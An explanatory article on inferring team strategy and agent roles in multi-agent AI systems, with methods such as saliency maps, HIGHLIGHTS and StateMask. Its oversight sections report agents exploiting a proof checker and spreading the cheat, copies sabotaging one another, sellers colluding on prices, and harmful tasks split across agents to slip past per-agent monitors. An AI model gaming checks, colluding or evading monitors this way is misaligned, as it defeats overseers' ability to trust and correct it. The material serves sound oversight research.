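# Explaining team strategy and agent roles in systems of opaque AI agents

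## What are team strategy, agent roles and opaque agents?

An AI agent is a program that takes in information and chooses actions. A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents working in a shared environment, and agents that pursue a common result form a team. The team's strategy is the pattern in how its members' actions combine, over time and across situations, to produce that result. An agent's role is its part in that pattern. An agent is opaque when an observer cannot directly see its reasons for acting, either because the observer cannot see its internals or because nobody knows how to interpret them. Explaining a team of opaque agents therefore means inferring its strategy and roles from other evidence, mainly the agents' actions.

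### Two kinds of team

Much of the research concerns teams trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more of it. In MARL, several programs do this in the same environment. Each agent is usually a neural network that picks from a limited set of moves. Applications include drones, industrial robots and video games. Nobody writes down the resulting strategy. *MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for summarising the behaviour of trained teams, describes coordination strategies as emerging from the agents' interactions.

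Groups of language-model agents are newer. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes a single agent as a language model with added memory, planning and tools, which runs in a loop of observation, reasoning, action and reflection. A developer divides a task among several of these agents. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the choice of agent profiles, which set each agent's responsibilities, tools and place in the workflow, from the choice of communication strategy, which sets which agents communicate and what they exchange. The messages are in ordinary language with no fixed format. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), their meaning can drift over several rounds even when no single message contains an obvious error.

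Language-model groups often start with a written plan of who does what, which MARL teams often lack. In an agent profile, "role" means an assignment, while Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, use it to mean only a player's number in a game. The part an agent actually plays may differ from either. *LumiMAS* (2025) cites a list of multi-agent failures by Cemri and colleagues that includes "Disobey Role Specification", in which an agent departs from its assigned responsibilities or confuses them with another's. When no roles were assigned, researchers have to identify them afterwards. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list this as an open challenge called "team identification", the grouping of agents with similar roles or policies.

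### Policies and joint policies

The standard mathematical model of a cooperating team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) describes an environment that has a state, meaning its true condition at a given moment. Each agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the state, and all agents then choose their actions in parallel. Their combined action changes the state, with some element of chance, and the team receives a single shared reward. "Decentralised" means that each agent acts on its own information. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the combined action.

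Since one observation may reveal little, an agent usually does better if it remembers its history, the sequence of its own observations and actions so far. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action for each history. The joint policy is the set of all the agents' policies, and for *n* agents it takes this form:

π(a₁, …, aₙ | h₁, …, hₙ) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

Here hᵢ is the history of agent *i* and aᵢ is its action. The multiplication means that the agents choose independently once their histories are fixed. Any coordination must therefore come from the histories, such as a message or event that several agents observed, or from conventions built into the policies during training.

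The same model applies to language-model agents. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) treats the prompt as the observation and the whole generated response, including any messages to teammates, as the action. A trajectory is the ordered record of observations and actions in one run; for a language-model agent, it is a transcript.

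An observer who tries to recover a joint policy from trajectories faces very many candidates. Suppose each agent has two actions and two possible observations, and a run lasts five steps. By Amato's formula, each agent then has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible deterministic policies, and two agents have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of policies. An explanation of the team has to be far shorter than a full statement of its joint policy, so it has to leave things out.

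MARL teams are usually trained by centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the training program may use information that no single agent will have later, such as the full state or the other agents' policies. Amato traces this approach to work on team decisions from the 1950s, which derived a solution for the whole team and then gave each member its part. In a common version, a separate network called the critic estimates how well the whole team is placed, and the training program uses that estimate to adjust each agent. After training, each agent acts only on its own history, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the critic is no longer used. The system that people later need to explain therefore lacks the component that had the most information about the team. A developer may have kept a copy of the critic, but an outside investigator usually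 has none. Even a copy would provide only an estimate of how well the team will do, without explaining how the team will achieve it.

### Four degrees of access

What an observer can learn depends on their access to the agents. With the least access, the observer has only trajectories or transcripts of past runs and cannot run experiments.

The next degree is the ability to query an agent, which means giving it an input of one's choosing and seeing the response. Hayler and colleagues did this with a small game called Cat & Dog. One player, Alice, sees whether a cat or a dog is present. She can switch a light on or off as a signal to her partner Bob without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that he sees the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. He can also decline to guess and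 gain half a point. The researchers prompted each language model 100 times from the same position and counted the answers. Several models, playing Alice, switched the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so the light carried no information. A few ordinary games could easily have hidden this, because Bob guesses right half the time by luck.

An observer who can also rerun the environment can change one thing and watch the effect on the team. In *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a trained team play 500 times to estimate its usual reward, then replaced some agents' actions with random ones to find out whose actions the reward depended on. They call their setting black-box because they could query only the agents' observations and actions. But their method also needs an environment that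 can be run thousands of times with altered actions, which is much more than query access. This is possible in a simulator but not for an incident on a live network, which happens only once.

The last degree is access to internal activations, the numbers that a neural network computes while it processes an input.

Other papers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs, and counts seeing some activations as grey-box access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) define a grey-box investigator as one who has logs, prompts and tool-call records but nothing from inside the model, and they count access to activations as white-box. In what follows, black-box access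 means that an observer can see or query an agent's inputs and outputs but not its parameters or activations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that real access is often fragmentary. For example, an investigator may have logs but no system prompts, or weights but no training data. In a team, the available fragments can differ from one agent to the next, since the team may combine models from several companies.

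An observer cannot read an opaque agent's reasons directly from its internals, but may still record the agent, query it and rerun its environment. An agent can be opaque even to an observer who has all its activations, because these are unlabeled numbers. Poupart and colleagues advocate methods that work on the weights and activations of deep neural networks, which they note are commonly called black boxes. An agent can thus become less opaque to an observer as interpretation methods improve, even if the agent itself does not change.

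Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to make them an exception, but this reasoning is one more output that an observer has to check against behaviour. In one failed game from the Cat & Dog experiments, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, wrote that nothing favoured one code over the other and then used "light on" for cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, called the opposite code the natural one. A model with a settled idea of the natural code should coordinate well with a copy of itself, so Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partner was an identical copy. Before this change, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases. Afterwards it did so in about 5%, and in the rest it turned the light on regardless of the animal. This does not prove that the reasoning in the earlier game had no influence on the choice.

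### Four levels of explanation

Explanations also differ in what they explain. Chen, Wang and colleagues sort earlier work on trained agents into two groups. Observation-level explanations identify the features of an agent's input that most affected its choice. Step-level explanations identify the moments in a run that mattered most for the final reward. Their own method gives agent-level explanations, which rank the team's members by importance at each moment. Wai and colleagues give group-level explanations, which describe the whole team. They define a strategy as a list of joint action patterns, each with the number of times it repeats and the interval in which it occurs.

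Cat & Dog shows how different these can be. One pair of agents shares the code "light on means cat" and always scores 10. At the level of the observation, Bob's guess depends on the light. At the level of the time-step, the score depends on the moment when Alice sets the light. At the level of the agent, replacing either Alice's signal or Bob's guess with a coin flip cuts the average score from 10 to 0, so the two agents are equally important. All of this is also true of a pair that uses the code "light on means dog". Yet if the two pairs swap Bobs, every game ends at minus 10. The lower levels leave out the agreement between the players, which is the strategy.

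### The two-door example

An even simpler case shows why the agreement can be invisible in any one agent's record. Two agents repeatedly choose door A or door B, and the team scores 1 whenever they choose the same door. In one version, both agents follow a shared signal, a fair coin that both can see, and choose A on heads and B on tails. In the other version, each agent flips its own coin.

| | Shared signal | Independent choice |
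|---|---|---|
| Both choose A (AA) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| First A, second B (AB) | 0 | 1/4 |
| First B, second A (BA) | 0 | 1/4 |
| Both choose B (BB) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Average score | 1 | 1/2 |
| First agent chooses A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second agent chooses A | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last two rows are the same in both columns. Someone who logs only one agent's doors sees what looks like fair coin flips in either case, and logging more of that agent's choices won't reveal the difference. Comparing the two agents' logs reveals it quickly, because independent agents match ten times in a row with probability 1/1024. The score has a similar property in the independent version, where the two doors together determine whether the team scored but either door alone gives no information about it. Information theorists call this synergy.

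The example simplifies one from *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), where two agents without memory cannot tell which of two states they are in. They lose R/2 per step on average if they randomise independently, where R sets the size of the rewards, but break even if they randomise together using a shared signal. The paper calls the source of this signal a correlation device and notes that someone could draw its random numbers in advance and give them to all the agents. The agents then do not communicate during the run, so an observer may find no trace of communication.

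All of this is consistent with the formula for the joint policy, because the signal is part of each agent's history and the agents choose independently given the signal. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) states the general result that a public signal turns a set of independent policies into a mixture of such sets. With two alternatives, as here, one bit of signal is enough. An observer who knows about the signal and can query each agent with it will find two simple rules and can combine them to work out the joint pattern. The single-agent record is uninformative only to an observer who sees the actions but not the observation they were based on. This is common with opaque agents, because the observer often does not know which part of a long input the agents are using.

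Even the joint record doesn't fully show how the agents coordinate. They might use no signal and alternate between AA and BB from memory. The frequencies would then match the shared-signal column exactly, and only the order of the rounds would reveal the alternation. Or the second agent might see the first one's door and copy it. That would produce the same frequencies and the same irregular order as the shared coin, but one agent would lead and the other follow, whereas under the coin their roles are equal. To distinguish copying from a shared coin, an observer has to intervene by rerunning a round, forcing the first agent through the other door, and checking whether the second follows.

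## Does an overseer need to understand the team as well as each agent?

An overseer is anyone who has to keep a system of agents within acceptable limits, such as the developer who deploys it or a regulator who inspects it. Overseers want to predict what the system will do, find the cause when it fails, decide who is responsible and choose where to intervene. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, describes group failures that "cannot be reduced to individual agents". This is too strong if taken literally, because someone who knew every agent's complete policy and the environment could work out what the team would do. But nobody knows this much about opaque agents. Overseers usually have only a partial account of each agent, often from tests in which it worked alone, and this can omit the factors that determine the team's result.

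### Predicting what a team will do

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, following an Indian convention. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations before this training and in 31 of 40 after it. As with the two codes in Cat & Dog, testing each model with partners that shared its convention would not have revealed the problem. An overseer who knew both conventions could have predicted the failure, but only if they had thought to compare them.

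A group of agents sometimes does worse than any member would alone with the same information. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which four agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire, and then voted. The facts that all four held favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. Groups running on the model Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts scored close to 100%, so testing agents alone would have led an overseer to badly overestimate how well most of these groups would do.

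An overseer cannot reliably predict a team's conduct from the conduct of a single agent. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business tasks both to single agents and to teams running on the same model. They scored proposals for the ten consultancy tasks on business value and on adherence to Anthropic's published rules of conduct for its models, and measured the two software tasks by results such as the share of misinformation recommended. Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on business value and worse on conduct. Single agents refused more tasks, but that explained only about 22% of the difference in conduct on the consultancy tasks. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

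The transcripts suggest why. Managers split each job into narrow parts, and ethical constraints that nobody wrote into a part tended to disappear. When some agents raised objections, the others stopped emailing them. With the newer Opus 4.5, the difference between teams and single agents nearly vanished on a hospital task and on the consultancy tasks, where it fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on a scale of 0 to 1. It did not shrink on a news-recommendation task, although both teams and single agents behaved better than with the older model. The GPT models tested showed no consistent difference. So a team does not always behave worse than its members, but an overseer can't tell from the members' scores alone whether it will.

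### Finding causes and assigning responsibility

When a team fails, the visible mistake may be a late effect of another agent's earlier one. Researchers tracing failures usually look for a "decisive error", a step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. A run can contain several, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows the usual benchmark rule of naming the earliest. Suppose one agent writes faulty code and two reviewers approve it, when a single rejection would have stopped its release. Correcting any one of the three agents would have prevented the failure, but under the rule the writer's error is the decisive one because it came first. This makes labels consistent for researchers, but an overseer assigning responsibility would also want to know that both reviews failed.

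The opposite problem arises when two agents each introduce a fault and either fault is enough to ruin the result. An investigator who checks whether correcting each agent alone would have saved the run will wrongly clear both. *DCFA* (2026), a method for tracing failures, handles joint errors by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most, so it still identifies only one of the two faulty agents.

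Finding the decisive error is hard even with a full transcript. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 language-model systems. The best of their three automated methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Current models may do better, but many automated methods don't rerun the team to test their answer. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), for instance, a language model reads the log and forms an initial hypothesis by estimating which correction would have rescued the run.

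An agent that contributes nothing can look busy in its own transcript. In Shen and colleagues' software teams, reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve a colleague's work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. One agent wrote a fairly balanced method for ranking news, then approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation. Its transcript shows a completed review, and an overseer has to compare that review with both agents' code to see that it gave no protection. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson expects agents to do this more deliberately if developers reward them for their apparent share of a team's success, because they would then have an incentive to do little, claim credit and obscure what others did.

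Conversely, a team's result may depend entirely on an agent that does very little. In a group like Anthropic's, one member might have the fact that settles the decision and need to send only one message. A backup agent can add nothing while the main agent works, then save the team when the main agent fails. To tell these cases apart, an overseer has to compare the team's results with and without the agent's usual actions, as Chen, Wang and colleagues did by replacing those actions with random ones.

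### The DeepMind case study

In September 2026 six Google DeepMind researchers published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers had set out to study how a large group of agents collaborates. They asked 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. Each agent had a mathematical persona and a separate workspace. The agents could post on a public board, message each other and read a shared library. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to the library. Once one agent's proof was accepted, no other agent could claim that problem. The instructions forbade cheating and threatened offenders with zero credit, but only the automatic checker enforced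 them.

The run started at 11:18 UTC, and by 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. Then an agent named prover-theta, stuck on a problem, found a flaw in the checker that let it pass off unproved conjectures as proved. Other agents found its submissions in the library, worked out the trick and saved it in their notes. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that some also spread it by direct message. Within 27 minutes the agents had claimed all 34 remaining problems.

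Of the fourteen agents that cheated, nine dismissed the rules outright and five refused at first but later joined in. One agent wrote that the threat of punishment "now appears to be a bluff", having watched others cheat without consequence. Another 24 agents objected, although nobody had asked them to police the group. Prover-beta audited the library and warned three others. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw in a private test, declined to use it, posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Others organised a boycott or demanded that the organisers strip the cheaters of credit and reopen the problems. The agents sent their complaints to a feedback address they believed reached the organisers, but nobody read the complaints until the run was over. The remaining 62 agents never noticed the cheating and kept working on real proofs until no problems were left.

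A reader who took the 100 transcripts one at a time could produce these counts and would find plenty of cheating, since the agents wrote about it openly. But that reader would miss how the agents' actions affected one another. In the transcript of one of the 62, the agent works honestly and runs out of problems, so it looks slow or weak at mathematics. The reason it ran out is in other agents' transcripts. Similarly, the cheating by 14 agents could look like independent lapses, when the timeline traces it to one agent and a shared library. A group-level account also shows how cheating led to more cheating, because each false proof left fewer problems for the honest agents and gave them more evidence that cheating went unpunished. It also explains why 24 objectors could not stop 14 cheats. The objectors could warn others but could not remove a proof or reopen a problem.

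All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro under the same prohibition, so a general description of how that model behaves cannot explain why they split into these groups. Their personas, what each agent read, and chance may all have contributed.

The group-level account also changes where an overseer would intervene. Removing Prover-theta after its first false proof entered the library would have left the proof there for others to copy. The researchers saw the same behaviour in other independent runs, which suggests that the set-up mattered more than this one agent. Better targets might be the automatic publication of accepted proofs, the rule that gave each problem to the first claimant, or the fact that complaints went unread. All three are features of the system that people built around the agents, and those people share responsibility for the result. Only reruns that changed one feature at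 a time could establish which mattered most.

### Do safe agents make a safe team?

Hammond and colleagues divide failures in multi-agent systems by the agents' goals and how people want them to behave. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, as in the driving experiment, while conflict is the same failure among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation between agents that people want to compete, such as sellers in a market.

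Anthropic produced the last two with ordinary instructions. In one experiment, researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without mentioning the other copies. The copies took each other for saboteurs, disabled accounts and shut down each other's processes, although nearly all groups running on Mythos 5 eventually agreed to a truce. In another, selling agents with the same wholesale cost agreed on minimum prices within three rounds when they had a private channel. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

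The DeepMind case doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. The agents shared a project but competed for individual problems, and the cheating spread mostly by imitation, without any agreement to cheat. Hammond and colleagues treat the spread of behaviour through a network as a separate risk factor that can contribute to any of the three failures.

The main lesson Anderson draws from recent incidents is that safety often fails to carry over from agents to groups. A group may lack a property that all its members have. He cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who show that agents can each be corrigible, meaning open to correction by people, while the group is not. A group may also have a dangerous ability that none of its members has. His example is GTG-1002, a hacking group that split a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Reid, O'Callaghan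 and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that safety can fail to carry over even when one organisation controls every agent, because agents can pass on errors or reinforce one another's mistakes.

His second lesson is that copies of a model tend to fail together. Anthropic saw this when agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity. One agent requesting access as often as it could would have been a nuisance, but they all did it, and in one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

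Anderson's third lesson is more speculative. He expects rogue groups to pursue more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others. He concedes that the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is mixed evidence, since those agents stuck to the modest goal of getting answers to their test. His fourth lesson is that training against one group failure can encourage another. Agents that readily defer to others may collude more easily, but training them to resist outside influence may make them harder to correct.

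### When simpler checks are enough

Checking a team's results takes less work than understanding the team, and it is enough when the check covers everything that matters and the overseer only has to accept or reject the result. Kumari describes DeepMind's checker as lightweight, with no full test of whether a proof established the intended statement. A complete test would have rejected the false proofs. The DeepMind researchers reply that patching checkers becomes a contest in which the cheating agents are faster and more persistent. That reply is less convincing for formal mathematics, where a much stricter check is possible, than for business advice or software, where nobody can specify every requirement in advance.

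Results can also hide how the team obtained them. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the Hugging Face incident began with a swarm of agents cheating on a cyber test. A correct test answer would not have revealed the break-in. Still, checking results can expose a group problem before anyone understands it. Shen and colleagues scored what their teams produced and found that the teams behaved worse. They needed the transcripts only to find out why.

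Monitoring each agent works when the harmful act is recognisable in one agent's record. It might well have stopped the DeepMind cheating early, because prover-theta recorded its discovery in its own memory and another agent wrote about speeding up its cheating. It is also adequate for agents that work separately, such as those Anthropic assigned to look for security flaws in different pieces of code, where a flaw missed by one agent does not affect another's work. It fails when each agent's part looks harmless. Anderson cites Makins and colleagues, who found that monitors reading one agent's record at a time miss harmful tasks split among several agents. A seller that matches a public price also looks harmless. Adding more reviewers does not reliably fix this, since simple review steps did not close the gap in Shen and colleagues' experiments. Reviewers that run on the same model as the agents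 may also miss the same things, so Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family.

The DeepMind researchers favour giving agents open channels that people can audit. They argue that agents without legitimate channels will set up hidden ones, according to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* In their experiment, the library and message board spread the cheating but also let other agents detect it. Such channels are enough only if agents use them for the coordination that matters and someone with the power to act reads them in time. DeepMind's agents met the first condition, but nobody read their complaints during the 27 minutes when doing so would have helped. Anthropic's sellers did not meet the first condition, because they coordinated through prices alone and left no messages to audit.

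## What do explanations of one agent's actions and states show?

Most methods for explaining trained agents deal with one agent at a time. The main ones date from 2017 to 2023, and researchers developed them largely on agents that play video games. They are post-hoc, meaning that they explain an agent after training without changing it. Observation-level methods look for influential inputs, and step-level methods look for important moments. An overseer can apply either kind to each member of a team in turn, but the results usually leave out how the agents' choices relate to one another.

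### Which parts of the input affect an action

A common observation-level method is to change a small part of the input, query the agent again and measure how much its output changes. Repeating this across an image produces a saliency map, in which brighter regions have a stronger effect on the output.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, applied this to agents playing Atari video games. They changed each frame by blurring a small region, because painting a grey square over it would have added new edges and colours. In Pong, for instance, blurring the ball makes its position uncertain. They calculated the saliency of the region around pixel (i, j) at time t as:

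S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

Here I is the sequence of frames up to time t, and I′ is the same sequence with the latest frame blurred around (i, j). The function u gives the network's score for each action before the network converts the scores into probabilities. The saliency is half the sum of the squared changes in these scores, so if the blur raises one score by 2 and lowers another by 1, the saliency is 2.5. The researchers drew a second map for the critic by measuring the change in its estimate of future reward. An observer therefore needs the scores of all the actions, not just the agent's chosen action, and also needs the critic for the second map.

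To check the saliency maps, Greydanus and colleagues built agents with a known flaw. They added pixels at the top of each frame that encoded a strong player's most likely move, and trained agents to predict that player's moves. Control agents saw random pixels instead. Both kinds learned to play at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. The maps showed a clear difference in all three games tested. When 31 students watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, 35.5% judged the control agent's strategy more robust, and this rose to 58.1% after they saw the maps.

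Maps can also point to faults in training. Some weak Ms. Pac-Man agents responded little to the ghosts, so the researchers examined the rewards and found that the agents lost no points when a ghost caught them.

One weakness of the formula is that it counts changes in the scores of actions the agent did not take. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap two enemy pieces. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it lowers the score of every move, so earlier methods mark it as important. They also mark a certain black pawn as important, because removing it makes a different bishop move more attractive.

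Their method, SARFA, starts from action values. The value Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. SARFA converts the values of all the available actions into shares that add up to 1. It then removes one feature, such as a chess piece, and calculates two quantities. The first, Δp, is the fall in the chosen action's share. The second, K, equals 1/(1 + D), where D measures how much the other actions' shares change relative to one another. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two:

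S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose removing a piece lowers the chosen move's share by 0.6. If the other moves keep their relative standing, D is 0, K is 1 and the saliency is 0.75. If their standing changes so much that D is 9, K falls to 0.1 and the saliency falls to about 0.17.

Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 chess players. The players solved 56.67% of them without a map and 72.41% with SARFA's maps, but only 40.84% with maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method and 24.60% with maps from another earlier method. Poor maps can therefore make players do worse than they would with no map. These results measure how well a map helps people find a good move, but they do not directly measure fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what drives the behaviour. A map could highlight the pieces that a chess player finds relevant even if the program chose its move in some other way.

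Later work has refined the maps further. For instance, the 2024 paper *Why the Agent Made that Decision* trains a separate network to produce one map for each available action, so an observer can compare the action the agent took with those it rejected.

### Testing the stories drawn from saliency maps

When a saliency map marks a region as important, people usually go on to explain what the agent is doing with it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment.

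The researchers then tested three such explanations in Toybox, a version of some Atari games that lets an experimenter change the game's state directly. Moving an object this way produces a valid new situation, whereas blurring or masking pixels can produce images that the game would never show.

The first test by Atrey and colleagues used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often knock a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight it, so observers commonly conclude that the agents have learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the maps should highlight the tunnel wherever it is. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. The agent may still have aimed at the tunnels it usually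 made, but the map was not evidence that it had learned a general rule about tunnels.

The second test used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers held the score constant, made it count down, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, so the score did matter, as the saliency map indicated. But the score's saliency pattern stayed close to the original in every case. Changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward, with coefficients from 0.041 to 0.274. Only one correlation was statistically significant, so the map was of almost no use for predicting which changes would do the most harm.

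In the third test, enemies near the player in Amidar looked brighter on the saliency maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for close enemies. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed at best a weak relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or farther away, the correlation was close to zero for all five.

These tests show that a plausible explanation can fail even when the map looks convincing, but they cover only two games and one training method, so they do not show how often this happens. This result is consistent with Greydanus and colleagues' success in finding the added pixels, which only required knowing whether a region had an effect. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps to form hypotheses and then testing them by changing the environment. Similarly, in a team, a map that highlights a teammate shows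 only that the agent's output depends on something in that part of the image. To find out whether the agent is following the teammate, an observer would have to move the teammate and watch what the agent does.

### Which moments affect the result

To find the moments when the choice of action matters most, Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score each state by the gap between its best and worst action values:

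I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

If a state's two actions have values of 0.9 and 0.1, its score is 0.8. If they have values of 0.5 and 0.45, its score is 0.05. The outcome in the second state may still be very uncertain, but the choice of action hardly affects the expected reward.

HIGHLIGHTS uses the scores to make a short video summary. In the main experiment, the program ran 50 simulated games of Ms. Pac-Man and showed each of the five highest-scoring moments in a clip of 40 consecutive states. The researchers showed summaries of three agents to 40 people and asked them to choose the better agent from each pair. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and about 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. In one comparison, they were more accurate with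 HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but no more confident.

Important moments often resemble one another, so a summary may be repetitive. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps whichever has the higher score. In an experiment with 48 other people, its summaries helped them distinguish the two most similar agents.

Amir and Amir acknowledge that the score depends on the number of available actions. In the state with values of 0.5 and 0.45, adding a third action worth 0 would raise the score from 0.05 to 0.5, even though no sensible agent would take that action. The values also come from the agent, so a badly trained agent may give a low score to a dangerous situation. *I Don't Think So* (2021) adds that two agents of very different ability can produce similar summaries if they act alike at the most important moments.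 HIGHLIGHTS is still a standard point of comparison. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which summarises policies in text, uses it as the baseline in a user study.

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) does not need action values. It collects complete runs with their final rewards and fits a statistical model that predicts the reward from the run. The model includes a Gaussian process, which predicts the result of one run from the results of similar runs, using a function called a kernel that measures how similar two runs are. Another part of the model is simple enough that people can see which steps the prediction depends on. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a method for defending agents against hidden backdoors, uses a related model whose kernel adds the similarity between individual steps to the similarity between whole runs.

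An observer could in principle fit such a model to old records without rerunning anything. But a step can predict a high reward without causing it, for example because the agent reaches that step only when it is already winning. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) also argue in *StateMask* that EDGE works poorly on long runs and that it is slow because it needs a new model for each run someone wants to explain.

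StateMask intervenes in the run instead. In Pong, an agent that has just hit the ball can move at random for a few steps without harm, because the ball is travelling away from it. A random move just before the ball returns will probably lose the point. StateMask trains a second network, the mask, to find the harmless steps. At each step the mask outputs 0 to keep the agent's action or 1 to replace it with a different action chosen at random. Its training objective is to minimise:

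|η(π) − η(π̄)|

Here η is the expected total reward, π̄ is the agent's original policy and π is that policy with some actions replaced by the mask's random ones. A mask that never replaced any action would make this difference zero and explain nothing, so the researchers require it to replace at least a set share of actions. A step counts as unimportant if the mask is very likely to replace the action there.

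Training the mask is a reinforcement-learning problem in which the original agent is part of the environment. Cheng and colleagues limit the size of each update, because a simple rule that raised the masked agent's reward when it was below the original agent's and lowered it when it was above could overshoot repeatedly. They can train the mask without the agent's parameters or action values, but they need to query its policy and run many simulated games. They report higher fidelity than earlier methods on ten tasks, from Pong to the strategy game StarCraft II.

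The mask can still mislead when two steps are interchangeable. If an agent has two chances to pick up a key and needs only one, the mask can make one attempt random but not both. It may then mark one attempt as important and the other as unimportant, although both matter equally.

Other researchers have used these ideas to improve agents as well as explain them. *RICE* (2024) uses the steps that StateMask identifies as important to help reinforcement-learning agents whose training has stalled. *GPO* (2025) applies the idea of critical steps to reasoning by language models, and includes a user study of whether the steps it identifies match people's preferences. As with the chess puzzles, agreement with people is weaker evidence of fidelity than a change in the result when someone alters the step.

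### What the methods find in the two-door example

In the two-door example, two agents score 1 for choosing the same door. Suppose the first agent chooses door A when a coin lands heads and door B when it lands tails. Its partner may follow the same coin, follow a separate coin, or copy the first agent's choice.

A saliency map of the first agent is the same in all three cases. After heads, the agent chooses A with probability 1. Suppose that it chooses each door with probability 1/2 when an observer blurs the coin until the agent cannot tell heads from tails. Applying Greydanus and colleagues' formula to these probabilities instead of the raw scores gives the coin a saliency of ½(¼ + ¼), or 1/4. Anything else in view has a saliency of 0. The map correctly shows that the agent uses the coin, but it does not show whether the partner sees the same one.

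The HIGHLIGHTS score for the same team and behaviour depends on what information the value function uses. With a shared coin, a value function that averages over the partner's choice gives each door a value of 0.5, because the partner chooses each door half the time. The score is then 0, as if the choice did not matter. A value function that takes the result of the coin flip as input gives door A a value of 1 after heads and door B a value of 0, so the score is 1.

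Neither score shows that the partner follows the same signal. A partner that always chose A would produce the same values of 1 and 0 after heads. An observer who knew the scoring rule could work out that the partner's door changes with the coin by comparing the values after heads and tails. But the HIGHLIGHTS score discards this information because it is 1 after both heads and tails.

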